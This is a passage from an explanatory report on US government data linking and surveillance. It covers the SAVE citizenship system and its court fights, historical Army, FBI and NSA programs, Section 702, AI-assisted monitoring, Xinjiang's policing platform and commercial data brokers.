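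The columnist William Safire warned that the program would give the government a dossier on every American, and members of both parties objected. Congress ended the program's funding in 2003, while it was still at the research stage. Critics had again stopped a project with a name, a director and a budget. But Congress allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that parts of the work had moved to other agencies.

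### The orders and agreements of 2025 and 2026

On March 20, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data. *Executive Order 14243* (2025) gives the aim as reducing duplication and better detecting "overpayments and fraud." Agency heads had to give federal officials prompt access to unclassified records and authorize agencies to share and consolidate them. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), they also had to secure "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data held by third parties.

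The government had good reason to want better matching. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, estimated improper federal payments at $162 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. Not all of that was fraud, but an agency that can't see another agency's record of a death or a salary will keep paying people it shouldn't. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, rejected that explanation for the order. Its *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy* argued that the order conflicted with good security practice and served deportation goals at the expense of privacy.

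Trump's order gave instructions but did not itself create a database. In December 2025 Representative Erin Houchin introduced a House bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), to write the order into law. Agencies' actual responses have to be traced case by case.

*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights advocacy group, describes three waves of events. In the first, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a group Trump set up to cut spending and modernize technology, gained access to agencies' systems. In the second, agencies shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In the third, the government tried to use federal data to remove people from state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo call all of this unlawful, but court rulings have been more mixed.

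In the clearest ruling, which concerns DOGE, Judge Denise Cote found in October 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, had broken the Privacy Act. *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the office had given 20 people administrator-level access without showing that they needed it or making sure they had completed privacy training. The office has since tightened its procedures. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that Cote had yet to decide on a remedy. The ruling establishes that outsiders got into a large file unlawfully, but not that they joined it to other files.

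DOGE's access to Social Security data is still in dispute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the access continue while a lawsuit went ahead. A federal judge in Maryland later allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence for their allegation, still unproven, that DOGE had ignored her orders to stop. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reported that she refused to reverse that decision.

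The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did share data with immigration authorities, though less than ICE wanted. In April 2025 it agreed to give ICE taxpayers' addresses under a provision meant for criminal investigations. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people that summer, and the IRS returned about 47,000 addresses, fewer than 4 percent. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington found that the disclosures had broken the law and halted them. In a separate challenge in 2026, an appeals court held that the plaintiffs could not contest the agreement between the agencies, because it only explained how to carry out a disclosure that a statute already authorized. That ruling did not settle whether the IRS had followed the statute.

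Trump also issued two orders on elections. The first, in March 2025, told DHS and the Social Security Administration to help states check voters' citizenship. The second, in March 2026, dealt with voting by mail and called for something closer to a national file. DHS was to draw up a list of eligible voters for each state from citizenship data, Social Security records and other federal information, according to *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?* (Lucas, 2026). States would not have to use the lists. Jason Snead of the Honest Elections Project told Lucas that the government did not want to be "complicit in fraud" by sending ballots to noncitizens.

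A district judge held the second order unlawful and blocked it. On August 24, the Supreme Court lifted the block in an unsigned opinion, *Trump v. California* (2026). The justices did not decide whether the order was lawful, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) explains. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "merely postpones adjudication," according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*.

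Within two weeks, another federal judge blocked the order for the November elections, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*, which covers a related case, includes a video about a Supreme Court decision to block the mail-voting rules. The state lists are therefore best treated as a plan.

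### SAVE, the system the government did build

The government did build a large citizenship-checking system. Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) grew out of a 1986 law that required a way for states to check immigrants' status, and it was first used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. States began using it to check voters in 2005, but it was of little use for that. Officials could check only one person at a time, and they had to enter an immigration number, which states often didn't know and most people born in the United States don't have.

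In May 2025 DHS let users search by Social Security number and upload lists of names. The system was soon handling more than a million requests a day, according to the Department of Justice. DHS made both changes at once, so that volume can't be attributed to the identifier alone. But this is close to a direct test of the HEW committee's claim about a universal number. The Social Security file and the immigration files had existed for decades, and a shared number made it possible to check almost any citizen against them.

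A state official fills in a spreadsheet with names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE sends the entries to the Social Security Administration, whose computer reports whether the details match, whether the person is alive and what the agency's citizenship field contains. If the response doesn't confirm that the person is a living citizen, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems when it has an immigration number, and an analyst reviews any case that remains unclear. Without an immigration number, the automatic search stops and SAVE asks the state for more information. Under the standard agreement, the state must ask the voter for proof of citizenship unless SAVE returns "U.S. citizen."

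This system links files without a central machine. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who heard the main lawsuit against it, called it "a centralized federal database," but her own account describes agencies that keep separate files and pass requests to one another. The government told the Supreme Court, however, that DHS also uses Social Security data to update its own records, so the files do not remain entirely separate.

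### How often SAVE is wrong

Most of SAVE's known errors occur because the computer finds the right person but the record is out of date. This differs from the John Smith problem, and better matching cannot fix it. Immigrants who get a Social Security number and later become citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit. In the meantime, its file may still list them as noncitizens. DHS staff knew about the problem, since internal documents from July and September 2025 included a warning that inaccurate data "could cause incomplete or false results."

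The government gave its totals for the results in court, and *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), from FactCheck.org, reported earlier ones. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) describes the broadest study, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Stella's *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*, in Democracy Docket, gives the study's main figures. Democracy Docket campaigns on voting rights, and its founder's law firm filed a brief against the government in the SAVE case. But *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026), from News From The States, reports the same error rate. For Boone County, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

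| Count | Voters checked | Flagged as possible noncitizens | Flagged voters who were citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice, September 2026 | More than 65 million confirmed as citizens, in 26 states | 28,635 | No figure |
| *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, March 2026 | About 49 million | About 10,000 | "Many" |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, December 2026 (Stella) | Millions | 0.018% | 22%, "likely higher" |
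| Travis County, Texas (Department of Justice) | No figure | No figure | 25% had already proved citizenship |
| Boone County (Cato Institute) | No figure | No figure | More than half |

The local figures vary too much for one error rate to fit every county. The 22 percent figure is probably too low, partly because citizens who ignore the letter asking for proof may never be counted as citizens.

SAVE's wrong flags are a small share of all voters checked but a large share of the voters flagged. If SAVE flags 0.018 percent of voters and 22 percent of those are citizens, it wrongly flags about one voter in 25,000, a rate some 25 times lower than the 0.1 percent in the earlier example. Across 200 million people, it would still produce about 36,000 flags, nearly 8,000 of them on citizens. More than a fifth of the flags are wrong because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare. Friedman and Orey report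 that when Utah audited more than two million voter records in 2026, it found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones.

So the system confirms citizens well but is much less reliable when it flags possible noncitizens. Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable, but valuable* that Friedman, the study's lead author, said the noncitizen results "need to be carefully vetted," and that the center still considered SAVE useful as a first screen. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, written for the Cato Institute, Richer (2026) expected little effect on elections and perhaps a small improvement in the voter rolls.

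The harm from an error depends on what the state does next. Texas gave flagged voters 30 days to prove their citizenship. Of the four naturalized citizens whose sworn statements Sooknanan relied on, two sent proof and stayed registered, and Texas canceled the registrations of the other two. The government pointed out that the plaintiffs had found only four such people. It also argued that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen and that the states make the decisions. That describes the software accurately, but under DHS's agreement, states must demand proof from everyone SAVE can't confirm, so those demands are a predictable result of the design.

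DHS has also claimed a much larger number, 250,000 noncitizens on voter rolls. PolitiFact noted that such totals usually shrink considerably after vetting, and that being registered does not mean having voted. Amy O'Hara, who once ran the Census Bureau's center for research on administrative records, warned in OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) that mismatched voter and citizenship files could also inflate the count in that report. A former bureau economist said the report departed from normal practice by not naming an author.

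### The SAVE lawsuit after the 2026 elections

DHS launched the expanded SAVE in May 2025. Its internal documents described the change as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025, and DHS published the required notices only after that, in the autumn. On June 22, 2026, Judge Sooknanan ruled that the expanded system violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. Sooknanan traced the Privacy Act back to the dispute over the National Data Center and quoted Kaysen's 1967 testimony about bringing agencies' data "into a single consistent body."

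The government replied that a 1996 law requires DHS to answer states' questions about anyone's citizenship and overrides other limits on sharing that information. States must also keep their voter rolls accurate, and five of them had sued because the old SAVE could not answer most of their requests. In July, two weeks after Sooknanan set aside the new system for everyone, a Florida court ordered DHS to restore parts of it for four of those states under a settlement.

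On September 4, an appeals court voted two to one against reviving the system. The Supreme Court revived it on September 25 by six votes to three. According to the docket entry in *Department of Homeland Security, et al., Applicants v. League of Women Voters* (2026), Sooknanan's order is on hold until the appeal ends and the justices have dealt with any further request to hear the case. The docket showed nothing new by late November. DHS is therefore still allowed to run the expanded SAVE after the elections, while judges decide whether it is legal.

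Voter checks are now a minority of the system's work. Federal agencies have submitted more than 298 million requests to check whether people qualified for benefits and for other purposes, mostly by uploading lists with Social Security numbers. The Department of Transportation requires states to use the system before issuing commercial driver's licenses, and the housing department planned a similar rule for some of its programs.

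### Was Gallagher right about function creep?

SAVE closely fits Gallagher's description of how a system with an innocent purpose gradually acquires others. It began as a check on immigrants applying for benefits, and over four decades DHS extended it to voters, people born as citizens and truck drivers. Officials had a reason for each extension, and usually a statute to cite, so the system of 2026 could develop without anyone having planned it in 1986.

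But SAVE was also chosen as an example because it expanded, and not every system in the same field has. In 2004 the Social Security Administration set up Help America Vote Verification to check the identity of people registering to vote. According to Stella, it still doesn't check citizenship, although the Bipartisan Policy Center now wants Congress to add that. The Census Bureau has faced the temptation to expand the use of its records for longer, and it has not become a source of files on named people for the police or the welfare office. This gives some support to Dunn's view that statistical systems resist misuse. SAVE, by contrast, searches records from agencies that already made decisions about individuals.

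The long delay also counts against a strong version of the argument. DHS's predecessor could have matched immigration files with Social Security records in 1986, when other agencies were exchanging billions of records. Doing so for the general population took another 39 years and a presidential order. Cheaper computers can't explain the delay. Agencies protected their files, the law required agreements and notices, and Congress stopped the most ambitious plan in 2003. The Washington Post columnist of 1969 was right that law and political custom mattered more than the machines, though those limits might not last, as Gallagher warned.

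Gallagher was *right* about welfare records. In 1968 he named welfare departments among those whose files would be linked, and Project Match began nine years later. He was *early* about joined records for the whole population. Only part of what he feared has happened, because SAVE is used to check a few facts about a person, not to compile a life history. His specific prediction, that a center built for statistics would turn into one for investigating people, has not been tested.

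## Government surveillance of protest and private communications

While Congress debated a proposed national data center, the US Army was already storing reports on political protest in its own computers. Representative Jackson Betts had warned that officials could use such a center to persecute their critics. The Army's files are a good test of that warning because they show what officials did with computers even without a national data center.

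### The Army's files on protesters

Christopher Pyle, a captain who taught at the Army's intelligence school in Maryland, learned of the program in March 1968, according to an interview in American RadioWorks' *Chris Pyle*. He described it in the Washington Monthly in January 1970, and Democracy Now! reports that his disclosure led to fifty congressional inquiries within a month. Sam Ervin's Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights held hearings in February and March 1971. Its staff then studied the surviving printouts and published their findings in *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972).

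Agents sent short reports on marches, meetings and speeches by telephone or teletype to Fort Holabird, the Army's intelligence headquarters in Maryland. By 1969, about 1,200 reports were arriving each month. Analysts there summarized the important ones on punched cards and added code numbers for the type of event, the organization and the people involved. The codes let the Army list an organization's members, find groups with members in common, or retrace a person's movements, sometimes down to the flight number and hotel.

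A separate file listed about 4,000 people, including priests, comedians, state legislators and a relative of a US senator. Pyle had seen a card on Arlo Tatum, who ran an organization for conscientious objectors. The card recorded only that Tatum had once spoken at the University of Oklahoma about the legal rights of conscientious objectors. Tatum and others sued, but in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not challenge the program solely on the ground that its existence discouraged people from speaking.

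Staff repeatedly assured the Army's civilian leaders that the biographical file did not exist. The leaders discovered it in February 1970 only because a courier brought them the wrong printouts. They ordered the Army to destroy its computerized reports, but in July they found that it could still reconstruct every report.

In 1971 Life magazine reported 25 million dossiers on civilians, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Computerised intelligence*. The subcommittee's staff estimated that the Army had reasonably current political files on at least 100,000 civilians. Life may have counted the 25 million cards in a Defense Department index of investigations, which included security checks on people who had worked for the government.

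The Army had not linked its own files, either. When the staff searched one Army computer's printout for 100 well-known names from another, they found only 22. The staff thought the material was useless even to the Army, whose general counsel called the files "the most worthless damn things I had ever seen."

Ervin found no malevolent intent. In his account, civilian officials gave vague orders during a period of riots, each level of command expanded on them, and officers treated demonstrators as they would have treated insurgents abroad. His account fits Vance Packard's efficient bureaucrat better than Betts's vengeful official, except that the Army's bureaucrats were not efficient. The files could still hurt people, because unverified reports on protests went into the dossiers the Army used for security clearances. Nobody knows how many people lost a clearance as a result.

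### What the FBI, CIA and NSA did

In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho, investigated the intelligence agencies. The table draws on two of its reports, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) and *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, and on the Rockefeller Commission, which President Gerald Ford set up to investigate the CIA.

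| Program | How officials got the information | What computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Army files on civilians, mid-1960s to 1971 | Agents, police and FBI reports | Indexed events, people and groups |
| FBI domestic intelligence, over 500,000 files at headquarters | Informers, wiretaps, hidden microphones and break-ins | Little, since the name index was on cards |
| CIA mail opening, 1953 to 1973 | Staff opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters | Indexed almost 1.5 million names |
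| CIA Operation CHAOS, 1967 to 1973 | Agents abroad and reports from other agencies | Indexed about 300,000 names |
| National Security Agency (NSA) telegram collection, 1945 to 1975 | Telegraph companies handed over copies | Helped find messages of interest in later years |

The worst abuses depended least on computers. Under COINTELPRO, its covert programs from 1956 to 1971, the FBI tried to disrupt groups it considered dangerous. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to drive people out of their professions, and provoked rival groups in ways that might have led to killings. These operations relied on informers and typed letters sent by mail. The Church Committee concluded that the government had worked "primarily through secret informants."

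The FBI also investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for more than 25 years for links to the Communist Party, although a report in the first year found that the association tended to avoid Communist activities. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's allowed agencies to handle essentially political intelligence. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check the names of people working for Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election and later a critic of the data center.

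So Betts was right that officials would use records against their critics. But they were already doing this before they had computers, and they did the most damage without computers. The machines mainly made it easier to find a name in a growing pile of reports.

### The labor of reading and listening

People still had to read those reports, which limited how many Americans the agencies could watch. The telegram program, SHAMROCK, was the largest interception program the Church Committee found. The NSA received millions of messages, and in later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month.

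Text was the easiest material to process automatically. According to a hearing of the Church Committee (1975), two of the telegraph companies began to supply the NSA with telegrams on magnetic tape, and the agency wanted any telegram that even mentioned a person on its watch lists. An NSA employee told the committee that the agency's first fairly sophisticated computer "dictionary scans", which compared messages with lists of words, dated from the mid to late 1960s, according to interview notes published by the document archive The Black Vault. The watch lists grew to include antiwar and civil rights activists because officials wanted to know whether foreigners were influencing them.

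Nobody could search speech this way. If 200 million people each spent ten minutes a day on the phone, with two people on each call, they would produce about 17 million hours of conversation a day. Hearing it all would take more than two million listeners working eight-hour shifts, so a government could record selected people but could not listen to everyone.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had served on the HEW committee, used speech recognition in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as an example of research that scientists ought to avoid. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews summarizes his reasons: the technology might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and listening machines could monitor telephones. Weizenbaum suggested that governments listened to few calls perhaps only because each one took up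 a person's time, a limit that machines could remove by discarding uninteresting conversations and giving officials transcripts of the rest.

Weizenbaum's critics mostly argued about his ethics. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, attributed the book's positions to "new left" ideology. Weizenbaum replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that such labels were now used the way "pinko" and "commie" once were. Buchanan made a better objection in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up work that had obvious potential for gross misuse or irreversible side effects they could not fully foresee. Buchanan pointed out that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would fail that test.

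Speech recognition later gave deaf people live captions and let people who could not type write by voice, so even if Weizenbaum was right about the wiretapping, he may have been wrong to want the research stopped. Buchanan did not discuss the telephone example, a prediction that could later be checked.

### What the 2013 disclosures showed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. The first article based on them described a court order that made a Verizon subsidiary hand over, every day, records of all its customers' calls. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said.

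The NSA kept these records for five years. An analyst started a search with a number that the agency reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. The computer listed every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then the contacts of those contacts. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, gave an example in which each number has 75 new contacts. A single search then returns 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third, or more than 427,000 in all. Analysts started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, so officials could truthfully call the searches rare even though each might reach hundreds of thousands of people.

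This got around the shortage of people to listen to conversations, because a computer can map who talks to whom without analyzing what they say. The HEW committee had called this kind of search "dragnet behavior" when states used it to check drivers.

The oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, although officials had at first credited the NSA's programs as a whole with helping to stop 54 terrorist plots. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended bulk collection that year. In 2019 the NSA ended the narrower program that had replaced it.

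Weizenbaum's prediction was more accurate than his critics might have expected. The Intercept reported in 2015, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had used software since the 2000s to turn speech into rough text that analysts could search. The documents did not show how often the NSA used it on Americans' calls. In 2014, The Washington Post reported that another NSA system could record every call in a foreign country and keep the recordings for 30 days. Analysts listened to less than 1 percent of them. The Intercept later named the Bahamas as one of the countries where the NSA used this system.

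The cost has fallen much further since then. In 2023 OpenAI charged 36 cents to transcribe an hour of speech. At that price, transcribing the 17 million hours in the earlier example would cost about $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could afford to do this. A government would still have to obtain the calls and deal with the software's mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand, people would have to check tens of thousands of innocent calls a day.

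### How Section 702 works

The NSA's other main program in Snowden's documents, which collects the communications of foreigners abroad, was still running in December 2026. Congress authorized it in 2008 through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Ordinarily, the government needs a court order for each target and must show probable cause that the target works for a foreign power. Under Section 702, a special court approves the general procedures once a year and officials choose the targets (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). An agency gives an American company a target's email address or phone number, and the company must hand over the messages.

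Officials may not target Americans under Section 702, but they can collect messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) puts "incidentally" in quotation marks when it describes this collection. FBI staff can later search the messages for an American by name without a warrant, and the dispute in Congress is mostly about these searches.

The number of foreign targets rose by 20 percent in a year, from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The number of FBI searches for Americans went the other way. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives these totals:

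| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A court opinion released in 2023 described serious misuse by the FBI, which had since tightened its rules. The opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had searched for information about 133 people arrested during the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The searches targeted people on both the political left and right, and a single search could cover thousands of people. But the opinion did not show that the FBI had harassed them as it had harassed the targets of COINTELPRO.

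In 2024 Congress wrote many of the FBI's new rules into law. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) counts 56 changes and reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show. The drop in searches, which ODNI attributes to technical controls and greater caution by staff, probably means less casual misuse. But the totals don't show how many of the remaining searches had a good reason, and the rules still let the FBI approve its own searches.

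The case for the program is much stronger than the case for collecting phone records in bulk. In 2009 the program let the NSA monitor an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan, which led investigators to Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. That figure measures how much officials use the program, not how often it prevents harm. The Zazi case also began with a foreign target, so it is little help in deciding whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

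### The law lapsed, but collection continues

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after two short extensions in April. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) describes this as the first lapse since 2008 and attributes the collapse of the talks to President Trump's choice of a housing official, Bill Pulte, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Many Democrats withdrew their support because, like Betts, they worried about who would control the system.

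Collection continued after the lapse because the law lets existing approvals remain in effect until they expire. The special court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk," though he thought it irresponsible for Congress to accept any avoidable risk.

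In November the intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the annual defense bill, and lawmakers had not settled the question by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before their party took control of Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

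### Using AI to search and sort

The need for human readers once limited surveillance, but AI can do some of that reading. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. Three labor unions sued that October, alleging that the government was using AI and other automated tools to monitor noncitizens' opinions. That year, immigration agents also began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with photographs in government databases.

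The best court record of recent political targeting describes work done mostly by people. At a July 2025 trial, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website that lists pro-Palestinian activists, and had written reports on some of them. Judge William Young ruled in September that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation because of their speech. As in the 1960s, the government didn't need advanced technology to go after critics, though with better software a team that size could have covered far more people.

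AI companies have disagreed with the government over such uses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes and said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. After the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and, after public criticism, added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

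They disagreed partly because "lawful" covers a great deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government could legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Gallagher had a similar worry in 1966, when the work would have taken many clerks. The department could reply that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do within the law. A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard if a competitor will sell a similar product.

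### What China has built

China shows what a government can do with similar technology when courts, elections and a free press do not restrain it. In Xinjiang, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines checkpoint records, camera images, phone data and reports from officials. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app in 2019 and found that it sent officers instructions to investigate people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

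According to a secret Chinese document that journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. The state joined people's records, acted on vague suspicions and punished people without a trial, which is close to the worst predictions of the 1960s.

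This picture does not apply to all of China, though popular accounts often extend it to the whole country. "Social credit" is a name for many separate programs, most of which deal with companies' regulatory compliance or with people who ignore court judgments. China does not give every citizen a single score based on daily behavior. Police databases in different provinces often do not connect, and local governments buy systems that work less well than advertised. Even in Xinjiang, officials visited homes and typed in much of the information by hand.

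Chinese security agencies are also interested in newer AI. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a tool to monitor social media for protests abroad. OpenAI did not confirm that anyone had used the tool.

### Capability, abuse and the loss of freedom

Weizenbaum was right about the capability, but early. Machines did remove the need for a person to hear every call, in the way he described, but the NSA didn't have useful tools until roughly three decades later, and they took longer to become cheap. It is less clear whether he was right about the harm. The NSA recorded a whole foreign country's calls, but nobody has shown that it transcribes all Americans' domestic conversations.

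Betts was right about the abuse, since federal officials were already collecting records on their critics and using them to do harm when he spoke. He was wrong to think they would need a data center, and the evidence from the 1960s does not show that computers caused the abuse. The subcommittee's staff wrote that American military intelligence differed from that of totalitarian states in "its intentions", not in its capabilities. China's government had many of the same tools and used them to intern people, which supports the staff's judgment and shows how much damage the tools can do once a government's intentions change.

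The prediction that freedom in general would not long survive was wrong for the United States, at least through 2026. Americans have sued the agencies, published their secrets, voted governments out and let a major surveillance law expire. People did become more careful in some ways. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Snowden's disclosures. That harm is real, but much smaller than what the House subcommittee predicted in 1968.

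Church's version of the claim was more cautious. In a 1975 interview that Holt quotes, he said that the agencies' technology could one day leave Americans with no privacy, and that the agencies had to work within the law and under proper supervision to avoid an "abyss from which there is no return." Congress passed laws and set up oversight after he spoke, so the survival of American freedom does not refute him, but it supports him only if those laws are the reason freedom survived.

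## Companies as collectors of personal data

The records that Dario Amodei said the government could buy in 2026 come from companies. Most of the congressional debate of the 1960s was about government files. Several critics also warned about companies, although some historians now argue that the period's critics watched the government while business built the larger system. Few of those who warned about companies foresaw what would make personal data so profitable.

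### The warnings about business

Companies traded lists of names before they had computers. In the 1940s, firms such as W.S. Ponton and Mosely Selective List Service rented out lists of likely customers for anything from seafood to cesspool cleaning, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The “Junk Mail” Men* (2019).

According to Igo, Myron Brenton's examples of commercial snooping included direct-mail advertising, life insurance inspections and probing job application forms. Packard's *The Naked Society* (1964) described how employers, stores and credit bureaus could use hidden microphones, cameras and lie detectors. One chapter was titled "The Lively Traffic in Facts about Us."

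Credit bureaus collect information on how people pay their debts and sell it to lenders. Miller wrote in 1971 that their trade association had files on about half of all Americans. Related companies sent investigators to ask people's neighbors about their drinking and sex lives, then sold the answers to insurers and employers. Gallagher's subcommittee held hearings on the industry in 1968. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Fair Credit Reporting* (1969) covers five more days of hearings, on a bill to protect people from "arbitrary and inaccurate" reporting. A House subcommittee considered the subject in March 1970. Cardon told the Federal Reserve's governors in *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the bill was generally meant to make sure reports were accurate and up to date.

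EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Fair Credit Reporting Act* dates the law to October 26, 1970. It let credit bureaus sell full reports only to buyers with an approved purpose, such as lenders, insurers and employers. People could learn the substance of their files and dispute it, and a lender that turned someone down because of a report had to tell them so. Bureaus had to remove most negative information from files after seven years. But Congress put almost no limit on what the bureaus could collect.

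Miller also predicted something much like the internet. Holt quotes the prediction that people would get most of their knowledge from "electronic information nodes" in homes, schools and offices, connected to local, national and international networks.

### What most of the critics missed

Even Paul Baran, who helped invent computer networks, warned Congress in 1966 about "large, remote-access computer systems." On that view, the danger came from whoever ran the big machines. Cheap personal computers changed this because small companies could afford their own data banks, and ordinary people bought devices that produced records about them all day.

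Josephson (1971) noted in *Miller*, a review of *The Assault on Privacy*, that millions of people already seemed willing to trade personal details for credit, insurance or welfare. A lender needs to know a person's income to decide on a loan. A free weather app likewise needs a person's location to show the forecast, but its owner may also sell that location to someone else, which helps pay for the app.

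The critics had a partial model for this in radio and television. Stations gave programs away and charged advertisers for the audience, but they could not tell which households were tuned in or what those households later bought. Computer networks made it possible to know both. Internet advertising in the United States brought in about $8 billion in 2000 and $259 billion in 2024, according to the industry's trade association.

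Advertising also made more information worth collecting. A lender has little reason to pay for another fact about a customer once it is confident that the customer will repay. A company that sells advertising has no obvious point at which to stop collecting, because almost any fact might help it predict what someone will buy next.

### From a phone to a buyer

Suppose a woman waiting at a clinic opens a free weather app that she has allowed to use her location. Her phone has an advertising identifier, a string of letters and numbers that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. Software in the weather app offers space for an ad in an automatic auction.

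To do this, it sends an advertising exchange the phone's identifier, the name of the app and often the phone's location. The exchange passes these details to many possible bidders. Their computers look up the identifier, estimate how likely she is to respond to a particular ad, and offer a price. The winner's ad appears on her screen a fraction of a second later.

The losing bidders also receive her details. Exchanges generally forbid bidders to keep them for other purposes, but this rule is hard to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company Mobilewalla had collected data even from auctions it lost. Mobilewalla settled, and the FTC finalized its order in January 2025.

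Mobilewalla is a data broker, a company that collects personal information from many sources and sells it. Brokers can also get people's locations without any auction, for example by paying app makers to include a software development kit, a ready-made package of code that sends data back to the broker. *How To Investigate Government Purchases of Commercial Location Data* (Harmony, 2026), a guide for activists, describes both routes. In 2020 the news site Motherboard found that a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads was sending users' locations to a broker whose customers included US military contractors.

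The broker then puts the woman's locations in order. The place where her phone is at night is probably her home, and property records may give her name. Removing names from such data does little to hide people. A 2013 study of the phone records of 1.5 million people found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. If she gives a store her email address, the broker may be able to add her purchases as well. Companies use the advertising identifier and the email address to link records about the same person, as federal agencies did with the Social Security number.

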